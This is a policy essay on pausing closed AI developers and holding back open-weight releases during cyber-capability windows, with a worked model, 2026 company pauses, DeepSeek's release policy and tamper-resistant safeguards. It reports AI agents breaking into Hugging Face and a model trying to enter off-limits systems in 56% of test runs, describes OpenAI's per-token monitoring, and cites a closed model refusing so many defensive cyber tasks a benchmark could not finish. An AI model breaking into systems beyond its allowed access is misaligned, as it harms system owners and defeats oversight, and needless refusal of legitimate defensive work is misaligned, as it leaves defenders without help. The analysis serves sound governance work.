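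According to Toner, a limited effort to delay the spread of an ability can lengthen a buffer, and so can better forecasting, which lets defenders start earlier. A pause on training closed models doesn't directly delay spread or improve forecasting. It delays the start of the next buffer, when closed developers reach the next ability, and it helps defenders only if it delays the end of that buffer by at least as much.

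Toner warns that her strategy could fail if AI advances very fast, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes released models much better at hacking. She also excludes loss of control from her argument, because people have little experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### An illustrative model

The dates in this model are invented. Closed developers reach threshold 1 at month 0 and, without a pause, threshold 2 at month 6. Open models trail by six months, so they reach the two thresholds at months 6 and 12. The pause starts at month 0, stops every closed developer, and delays their arrival at threshold 2 by its full length. Defenders keep using existing closed models.

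The effect of pausing closed developers depends on whether open developers advance at the same speed regardless of what closed developers do, or only follow them, always matching closed models six months later.

| Pause | Open developers | Closed models reach threshold 2 | Open models reach threshold 2 | Second window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| 3 months | Own clock | Month 9 | Month 12 | 3 months |
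| 6 months | Own clock | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
| 3 months | Only follow | Month 9 | Month 15 | 6 months |
| 6 months | Only follow | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |

Open models reach threshold 1 at month 6 in every row, so the pause doesn't change the first window.

If open developers progress independently of closed ones, the pause doesn't delay the date when anyone can download a model with the second ability, but it halves the time defenders have with a closed model before that date. A nine-month pause would be worse, because open developers would reach threshold 2 three months before any closed developer did.

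In this case, the pause still delays the second ability by three months, so nobody has it between months 6 and 9. If the threshold concerns loss of control, that delay is a large part of the pause's purpose, because it gives laboratories time to make their systems safe before they build a more dangerous one. If the threshold concerns misuse, the value of the pause depends on the closed model's safeguards. With weak safeguards, attackers would have used the closed model from month 6, and the pause prevents that. If the safeguards are strong, the pause mostly hurts defenders, who would have gained much more than attackers from those three months.

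Real developers probably fall between the two cases. Let p be the length of the pause in months and s the share of the delay that passes on to open developers, so that s is 0 if they progress independently and 1 if they only follow closed developers. Open models then reach threshold 2 at month 12 + sp, and the second window lasts 6 − (1 − s)p months. With a three-month pause and s at one half, open models reach the threshold at month 13.5 and the window lasts four and a half months. A pause on training alone never makes the second window longer than six months, because s can't be more than 1.

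The same formula gives the longest pause that leaves defenders enough time. If they need at least D months with the closed model, the pause p can be at most (6 − D)/(1 − s) months. If they need four months, the limit is two months when the pause doesn't delay open developers (s = 0) and four months when half of the delay passes on to them (s = 0.5).

The results change if a three-month pause also takes the first closed model off the market, so that defenders can't use it until month 3. If open developers' progress doesn't depend on the closed model, they still reach threshold 1 at month 6, and the first window shrinks from six months to three. If they depend entirely on training on the closed model's outputs, withdrawal delays them until month 9, and defenders still have six months, from month 3 to month 9.

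| Who can use the first closed model during the pause | First window, open developers on their own clock | First window, open developers dependent on its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 6 months | 6 months |
| Nobody | 3 months | 6 months |
| Only verified defenders | 6 months | 9 months |

Keeping access for verified defenders is at least as good as the alternatives in both columns, and it is the only modeled arrangement that lengthens a window. It works only if verification keeps out developers who want to train on the model's outputs and lets in the defenders who need the model, including small ones.

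Under a pause on release alone, closed developers would keep training in private and still reach threshold 2 at month 6. If they gave that model to verified defenders straight away, the second window would stay at six months even if open developers kept to their own schedule.

The model also assumes that closed developers are delayed by the full length of the pause. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that AI laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments. If a pause stops only the large training runs, developers can keep experimenting and may make up part of the delay afterwards. A three-month pause might then delay threshold 2 by only a month or two, which would reduce both the benefits and the drawbacks of the pause.

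### Do open developers follow, or advance on their own?

Nobody has measured s directly, so a regulator has to infer it from the reasons open models trail closed ones. The main candidates are access to closed models' outputs and to chips.

Epoch AI notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A developer this far behind could try to catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs (distillation). Epoch doubts that inventing or copying closes much of the gap, because the richer laboratories can also do both. It thinks distillation might let a developer reach a given level of capability with several times less computing power, though it calls the evidence patchy.

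Distillation doesn't need much data. Epoch estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, into a smaller one. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude, and Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from its interactions with Claude. But to learn long reasoning, a model usually also needs reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and another model's answers can't fully replace that.

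A rough calculation also suggests that open developers get outside help. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months, and that the computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Together, these rates halve the cost of a given ability roughly every six and a half months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would then be about 22 months behind, much more than the four to seven months that testers find in cyber. If distillation cut the cost by another factor of four, the delay would fall to just under nine months. This is weak evidence, because training costs may have fallen faster for language models than for image classifiers.

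Amodei goes further in his statement for Anthropic, saying distillation can bring the Chinese frontier to within a few months of the American one, but not level with it or ahead of it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the models it says others are copying, but Epoch's analysis points the same way. If both are right, a training pause that left old models on sale would let open developers keep distilling until they were close to those models. They would then have no stronger outputs to learn from, and s would be fairly high.

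**Distillation may not pass on the dangerous abilities.** Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched leading models on general benchmarks but did much worse at building exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced cyberattack requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would see few examples of that work and would learn general skills but not exploit-building. This fits the results, but so does the simpler explanation that Moonshot hadn't trained K3 much on exploit-building.

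Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows what an open developer can do when it trains for cyber tasks. *GLM-5.3*, the model card, reports that the model solved 105 ExploitGym tasks within the two-hour limit, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2 and 216 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. By Z.ai's own figures, it went from 13% of Sol's total to 49% in one round of post-training. A pause on closed developers would not have stopped this training. Z.ai didn't need exploits written by a closed model, because its model learned from its own practice.

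Some of Z.ai's progress could still depend indirectly on closed laboratories. When one laboratory shows that something is possible, others put effort into repeating it. Epoch AI notes that academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months. A pause that stopped the next such advance would leave open developers with nothing to copy. But they already know that models can build exploits, and Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by doing more of what it already knew how to do.

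The newsletter Interconnects predicts that open models will remain in "perpetual catch-up", with coding as the likely exception. Public code is plentiful, and a computer can check automatically whether a program works, so developers can reward a model for success without needing a stronger model to judge its answers. Exploits can also be checked automatically in a test environment, so exploit-building is one of the abilities that open developers are most likely to improve independently of closed developers.

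Amodei says China can't build stronger models than the United States without American chips, and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap may be widening. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States restricts, and Epoch expects some smuggling and renting of chips to continue. If a chip shortage does hold open developers back, that doesn't mean their progress depends on closed developers. A developer short of chips has the same number of them during a pause as before it, so it can keep advancing at its own pace, though slowly.

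This affects the model's starting numbers. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes the measured lag, which it calls the backward-looking gap, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. The model's input should be the forward-looking gap, which is a forecast. If a chip shortage delayed open models' arrival at threshold 2 from month 12 to month 14, a three-month pause would leave five months of the second window even with s at 0. If open developers sped up and reached it at month 10, the pause would leave one month.

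Such forecasts can look wrong before they turn out to be about right. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited its strong benchmark results as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But K3 was far behind on the exploit tests that two governments ran. In October Epoch AI put the best open model six to seven months behind in cyber, which is within Amodei's range.

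For a cyberattack threshold, a regulator should assume that s is low, perhaps a quarter or less, because GLM-5.3's progress came from training that closed developers can't interrupt. For general ability, distillation makes a higher value plausible, perhaps one half. Comparable evidence about open developers' progress in biology doesn't exist, so a regulator should plan for s at 0 there. Assuming too high a value would make a long pause look harmless even as it used up the second window.

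### How defenders have used the time

The best evidence that a window can be useful comes from the Firefox browser. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, then one of the strongest closed models at cyberattack, instead of selling it to everyone. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that month, about as many as in the previous fourteen months combined.

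Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the results to both more capable models and Mozilla's much better techniques for steering them, running many at once and filtering out false alarms. An organisation without Mozilla's engineers would probably get far less from the same access. Most hospitals and small firms will benefit from a window only when their suppliers fix the software and they install the updates.

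Installing updates may take longer than finding bugs, and finding bugs faster helps less if users don't get the fixes any sooner. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix because some users are slow to update. Attackers can still learn from the published fix where the weakness was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built attacks from published Firefox fixes. The attacks covered six releases, cost about $1,000 each and needed only one click from a victim.

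The window between Mythos Preview and a similar open-weight model was short, at least on exploit-building. GLM-5.3's weights came out four to five months after Mythos Preview, and Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score for it within three points of the one CAISI gave Mythos Preview. The two tests used different set-ups, so the scores may not be comparable, but the gap between the releases is consistent with the lag AISI measured.

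American laboratories also ran wider defensive programmes. In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn describes how Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak worked with companies, foundations and governments to find and fix weaknesses before open models could exploit them. jyn thinks the programmes did a lot of good but not enough. Both later became paid products, which leaves out defenders who can't pay. Meanwhile, jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings can run GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller open model from Z.ai, day and night on attacks that need hardly any human involvement.

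**Defence with open models.** Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 during the July attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, calls this overstated because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

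SaferAI's own tests support part of each position. GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many cyber tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark on it. Hugging Face had the same trouble with closed models in July. If a pause locked defenders out of closed models, they could still use open ones, but they would lose their advantage because attackers have the same open models.

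In biology, even the full window might not be enough. Amodei warns that a capable model might quickly help somebody turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. A six-month window is therefore too short for a new vaccine, even with three extra months. Six months might be enough to pass laws on screening DNA orders, or to buy masks, if officials start when the developer makes its finding.

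### The company pauses of 2026

Company pauses in the summer of 2026 show how laboratories use the time, but none was a triggered pause, because each company acted alone.

OpenAI's pause began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its frontier models from doing any research work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It then let each workload resume after checking that it could run safely. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

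Separately, on 7 August OpenAI said its unreleased model Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack, and slowed the model's release. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

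OpenAI used the time mostly to improve its internal security. It isolated risky jobs from the internet and from one another, removed shared services that an agent might exploit, and extended its monitoring. The new system examines every token a model produces and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, and says that the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing for the hack investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

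On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at Critical and said that it was safe enough to release. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of runs with its production safeguards removed, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and it attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so the pause can't explain all of the improvement.

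Defenders didn't get the full benefit of Astra straight away. OpenAI planned to give its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and to other verified defenders later. It also warned that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate defensive work. A company can therefore shorten defenders' preparation window even without a pause, by making its model hard for them to use.

OpenAI restarted its largest held run on 28 August, the day GLM-5.3's weights came out. OpenAI attributes the restart to its new safety and security requirements and doesn't connect it to GLM-5.3. Even if the hold began in mid-July, it lasted only about six weeks. In the model, a six-week pause with s at 0 cuts the second window from six months to four and a half. If only one closed developer stops, the others can still give defenders a stronger model in the meantime. A triggered pause stops the others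 too, so they can't do this.

Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks after announcing the model while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. During that time, Axios reports, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with the lasting rule at OpenAI and Anthropic that organisations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting weaknesses. Two weeks may be enough for a partner to find some serious bugs, but it is very little time to get fixes onto other people's machines.

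OpenAI let each job resume once it met the new security requirements, and on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. A triggered pause could use the same rule for loss-of-control thresholds, where a laboratory should not resume until it can contain its own systems. A pause triggered by a misuse threshold should also expire on a set date unless regulators renew it, because each further month may take away time that defenders need with the next model.

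## Deciding whether to hold back further open releases

If open developers keep advancing during a pause, defenders get less time with the next closed model before an open one matches it. The drafters of the pause can try to recover that time with a hold, a period in which an open developer keeps a finished model's weights private. In the illustrative model, where p is the length of the pause and s is the share of the delay that passes on to open developers, a hold of h months makes the second window 6 − (1 − s)p + h months long. A hold of (1 − s)p months therefore recovers all the lost time. For a three-month pause with s at a quarter, that is two and a quarter months. The same hold would also lengthen the first window, which a pause on training doesn't change.

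This arithmetic assumes that every open developer able to reach the threshold takes part. Suppose three of them would publish at months 12, 13 and 14, and the first agrees to wait three months. Defenders gain only one month, because the second developer still publishes at month 13.

### Five ways to write the rule

**Leaving open releases alone** requires no power over foreign companies and takes nothing from the hospitals and researchers who rely on open models. It is also reasonable if tests have confirmed that a published model is already well past the threshold, since another like it adds little risk. Otherwise it gives up whatever part of the window a hold would have saved. It also leaves a gap in the pause, because some companies both sell closed models and publish weights. If a pause on release exempted published weights, a paused developer could comply by posting its new model online.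 The rule therefore has to cover open releases by participating companies, whatever it does about outsiders.

One option is to hold back only models at or above the threshold. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI takes roughly this position when he says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", as The Next Web reports. This rule would leave most open releases unaffected and require no more of open developers than closed ones have already accepted. Its weakness is that a model released just below the threshold may cross it after someone else trains it further. It also gives developers a reason to test their own models less thoroughly, because a short time limit and simple tools produce lower scores.

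**Holding back models within a margin below the threshold** requires drafters to choose the margin, and the evidence supports very different numbers. Suppose the threshold is 60% on ExploitBench. A margin of four points, about the most OpenAI gained from extra cyber methods on gpt-oss, would have let Z.ai publish GLM-5.3 at 54%. But the last round of post-training added about 30 points to that model, and another round as productive would have carried it well past the threshold. A 30-point margin would have held back GLM-5.3, but also Kimi K3, which did not achieve code execution on any task when two governments tested it.

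The margin can be smaller if the rule also binds the maker's next release. Withholding the current version only prevents other people from building on it, because Z.ai can keep training in private either way. When the maker is bound, the margin has to cover only what outsiders could add, which is probably about four points unless a well-funded laboratory trains the model further.

Withholding weights hurts some developers more than others. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases bring Chinese start-ups attention, investment and staff, and that a chip shortage makes it hard for them to serve users while training the next model. A start-up that can't publish its weights may have no good way to sell its model. Alibaba can sell its models through its own cloud business. It kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 on its own service, which Webster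 thinks it did for business reasons, and later published the weights of its largest Qwen 3.8 model.

One option is to require testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei wants this, with an exemption for less capable models from start-ups and universities. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes an American law requiring an independent assessment of whether a frontier model is safe before any laboratory releases it in the United States. Testing gives the regulator the information that every other option depends on, without prejudging whether openness makes a model more dangerous. But it can hold back a release only if someone has the power to act on the results.

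The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a weakness in a proposed American framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could ship anyway, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. This flaw is tolerable for a closed model, which the developer can withdraw when the results arrive, but a late result is nearly useless once weights are published. Drafters who want a deadline could let developers release closed models when it passes, but extend it briefly for open ones.

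The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues that people will modify an open model into thousands of variants, so a federal test of the original could be obsolete within days and still leave users with a false impression of government approval. It adds that mandatory testing leads towards licensing and favours companies that can absorb months of legal costs. The first objection is fair, but a tester can allow for it by attacking the model as outsiders would before publication, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The legal costs are harder to avoid, because Amodei's exemption protects small developers only while their models stay well behind the frontier.

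A developer could release a model in stages. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines Lab, the company led by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, proposes testing a model, supporting defenders, and widening access step by step. SmarterX describes the steps as running from a monitored service to a full release of weights, with each step depending on evidence from the last. Özcan and colleagues also propose tiers that tie the degree of openness to demonstrated safety. A staged release suits a pause well because the developer can earn money, and defenders can use the model, before attackers get a copy without safeguards.

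Developers learn less from the early stages of a staged release than it may seem, because use of a monitored, filtered service doesn't show what somebody will do with the same weights after three weeks of further training. The final step is also as irreversible as an immediate release. Giving partners the weights themselves increases the risk of theft. A stage that ends on a set date may end before anyone has installed a fix, so it would be better to end it when the partners have fixed the serious weaknesses they found and a stated share of users have updated.

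A pause aimed at cyberattack capabilities probably needs a combination of measures. Members of the agreement would hold back the weights of models above the capability threshold or slightly below it, and give security partners access before releasing them openly. Open developers outside the agreement would be offered the same tests, done quickly, and the same partners. If they refused, defenders would still get test results, but only after the weights were published.

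### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3, holding back the open weights for only two weeks, from 14 to 28 August 2026. It was already selling the model on 14 August, through subscriptions and its own paid service. It kept the sensitive exploit-building functions for vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and added safeguards meant to refuse malicious requests while allowing legitimate security testing. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before.

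On the day of the announcement, Z.ai also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers. Axios reports that more than 1,000 of them were critical or high in severity, and that maintainers of open-source projects could ask Z.ai to scan their code. The purpose of a hold is to find weaknesses in widely used software before publishing a model that can attack them, but dealing with 2,436 of them is a great deal of work for volunteers.

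The safeguards are a less impressive use of the time because, as Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement, it could not control how people used or changed the model once its weights were public. Hugging Face's page for *GLM-5.3* has since shown more than 410,000 downloads in a month, though that count probably includes many repeat and automated downloads.

When Z.ai announced the tests, it said the hold would last roughly two weeks. That left little time to deal with a bad result, though Z.ai could have extended the hold. During a pause, a hold like this would add half a month to the window, less than a quarter of the time defenders lose from a three-month pause when s is a quarter. A longer hold would hurt Z.ai more than a delay hurts a closed developer, because Z.ai's model only tied Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Moonshot had already published Kimi K3. A regulator who wants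 Z.ai to wait two months would probably have to get Moonshot to wait two months as well.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek went further on 3 December, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. It assesses each candidate model in four areas (cyberattack, chemical and biological risk, harmful manipulation, and loss of control), and it decides separately whether to offer the model as a service and whether to publish its weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that permission for the service does not extend to the weights.

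DeepSeek defines its levels by comparison with other companies' models, so a pause would change what the levels mean. The last column of the table is an inference from those definitions.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights | What a pause on closed developers would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | The applicable safety assessment | Raise the ceiling only as other open developers publish |
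| L2 | At or above that model, below the frontier reference models | Analysis against red lines, strict mitigations, tests without service-side safeguards, approval by an ethics committee; staged release to be considered | Shrink the level as open models approach a frontier that has stopped moving |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference models | The red-line analysis must show a documented margin of safety; otherwise no release | Bring the level within reach sooner |

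According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek sets the level separately in each area, so a model that trails on general rankings could still be at L3 for cyberattack. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek may pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

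According to the table, a pause on closed developers would make DeepSeek's policy stricter without anyone negotiating with the company. In the illustrative model, open developers reach threshold 1 at month 6. Without a pause, closed developers reach threshold 2 in the same month, so a DeepSeek model at threshold 1 is behind the frontier and falls into L2. With a three-month pause, the closed frontier is still at threshold 1 in month 6, and the same DeepSeek model falls into L3. The effect would be even stronger if the closed model that triggered the pause stayed private, since DeepSeek can hardly compare its own model with one it has never been able to test.

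The lower boundary has the opposite effect. If Moonshot published a model at the threshold, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall to L1 and need neither the committee's approval nor a margin of safety, even if it was dangerous. The ratchet objection applies here too, because the least careful open developer would set the limit. DeepSeek partly answers this by recording each model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, but it is unclear how much weight the cumulative figure carries in a decision.

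DeepSeek judges its own models. According to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the company's red lines rest mainly on expert judgment and the international discussion of frontier safety, and it documents the margin of safety internally. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the company's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and invites outside experts when it sees a need. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

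DeepSeek has shown some signs that it will let outsiders check. It promises a model card with each release, summarising the test results and the reasons for the decision, and it commissioned Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. The assessment came out on 25 November. Such disclosure is unusual in China. The Bulgarian report cites an October analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

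The policy could soon be tested. 刘 reports that Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to give itself more time to prepare safeguards, and that OpenAI has also paused some internal training. If closed frontier developers slow down while DeepSeek continues, DeepSeek's next flagship could be the first model to reach L3 in some area. A regulator planning a pause would learn a lot from the committee's decision, and could ask DeepSeek now to share the analysis behind it once it is made.

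### What an open developer can offer in place of filters

An open developer has to build protection into the weights, and that protection must withstand attempts to remove it. The most promising way is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material, so that removing its refusals doesn't expose that material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. To save computation, they first used a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents, and a small trained classifier then decided which of those to drop. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

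They then used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for the models' dangerous knowledge, and attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biothreat text. Safeguards added after training usually fail after a few dozen steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, with no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. An attacker would therefore need a large collection of hazardous text as well as computing power, and most novices don't have such a collection.

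The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. This is a serious limit, since attackers can connect a model to the internet. Kimi K3.1 Pro also has about 400 times as many parameters as the filtered models, and larger models can learn more from the little that a filter misses. Scores on multiple-choice questions don't measure how much the filter would reduce actual risk.

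Filtering will probably do less against cyberattack. GLM-5.3's unexpected gains suggest that the ability to build exploits comes from general programming skill and practice, and no developer can remove programming from a coding model. Moonshot removed cyber data from K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on the company's own hacking test by less than ten points. Alibaba and Tencent have also released models with reduced offensive abilities, according to the Bulgarian report, which gives no scores for them. A regulator should ask for those scores and for how quickly practice on cyber tasks restores the removed abilities.

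With **tamper resistance**, the developer lets the model learn as usual, then trains it so that later fine-tuning fails to bring the dangerous ability back. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the weights until the attacks stopped working. It reported safeguards that held for hundreds of fine-tuning steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) found that small changes to the attacker's set-up could break such defences. A claim of tamper resistance therefore deserves little trust until people who want to break the safeguard have tried, using methods the developer didn't choose.

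**Modular training** tries to make dangerous knowledge removable. During training, the developer lets hazardous documents change only a set portion of the weights, then deletes that portion before publishing the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did with a method that tries to erase knowledge after training. The approach also worked better than filtering out hazardous documents when some documents were mislabeled, which matters because no one can label billions of documents perfectly.

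In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei mentioned newer research on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio as a promising way to make open models safer. If it works at full scale, it would fit a pause well, because the developer could give verified defenders the complete model through a monitored service and give everyone else weights without the dangerous part. Thinking Machines is investigating a related question, whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. That seems plausible for biology but may not be for cyberattack, which overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

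Other safeguards run outside the model. Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open model, screens text and images against written rules. A hospital that runs an open model can install Shieldstral to catch misuse by its own staff, but an attacker won't install it, so its availability should not affect the decision to publish a model.

A regulator could combine these methods by allowing early release only if the developer shows that an independent team can't restore the dangerous ability with a stated amount of hostile fine-tuning and with search tools attached to the model. In biology, a developer might meet this condition today by filtering the training data, at least if the model can't make much use of material that attackers supply. In cyberattack, nobody has published evidence that would meet it.

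### The dispute of July and August 2026

The arguments over these options intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The Trump administration was weighing sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 24 July a group of companies replied with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend. Anthropic did not sign.

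The signatories acknowledged that a developer can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they opposed prohibition and "premature restrictions". They argued that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't see, so a few closed providers become single points of failure. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" rather than to an assumption that closed systems are safer.

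Amodei replied the following Monday that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who would ignore the ban. Supporters of the letter, including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of protecting its business. Amodei accepted that a ban would shield Anthropic from competition but denied wanting one. Anthropic would still gain if testing slowed its open rivals more than it slowed Anthropic, which is a reason for a body independent of the companies to set the tests.

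Both sides rejected a ban, accepted testing in some form, and wanted the law to deal with unlawful copying of closed models. They disagreed about when a restriction may begin. Waiting for demonstrated harm works for most products, because the maker can stop selling a product that hurts people. Once a developer has published a model's weights, however, it is too late to withhold them. The signatories' standard therefore suits rules about how people use a model much better than it suits decisions about whether to publish one. Their warning still applies to withholding a model on the basis of a guess, but relying on a test result addresses much of it.

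Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took a harder line on 17 August, three weeks after OpenAI signed the letter. He linked to Z.ai's announcement and warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. The two positions are consistent, since someone can oppose a ban and still think a particular release is dangerous. But OpenAI sells a competing product, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. The newsletter suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had failed at building exploits. GLM-5.3 did much better on the same kind of task, so K3's results offer little reassurance.

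The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories a safe harbour from antitrust law if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. The laboratories want the safe harbour because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and they want to cooperate against security threats and the theft of their models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. The institute worries that developers everywhere will build on models from companies under Beijing's control.

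Parts of the bargain would help a triggered pause. Rivals who agree to stop together may also need protection from antitrust law, and the independent evaluation would already be in place. But a laboratory legally committed to publishing on a set date would have to choose between that commitment and the pause, unless the law suspended the schedule whenever a threshold finding was made public. The institute also says there is a narrow range of models that are both strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish. Each advance by Chinese developers raises the strength needed to compete without making stronger models any safer to publish.

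### Who can require a hold

The European Union has the broadest legal power over open models. Its AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers who place systemic-risk models on the European market, wherever they are based, must evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

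Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information and access to a model, and ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It doesn't approve models in advance. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ criterion, which may give officials some warning, but it can then publish without waiting for an answer. A recall after publication would take the weights off the official page but leave every downloaded copy in place. The fines would matter to Mistral or Amazon, but much less to a Chinese start-up with no European office.

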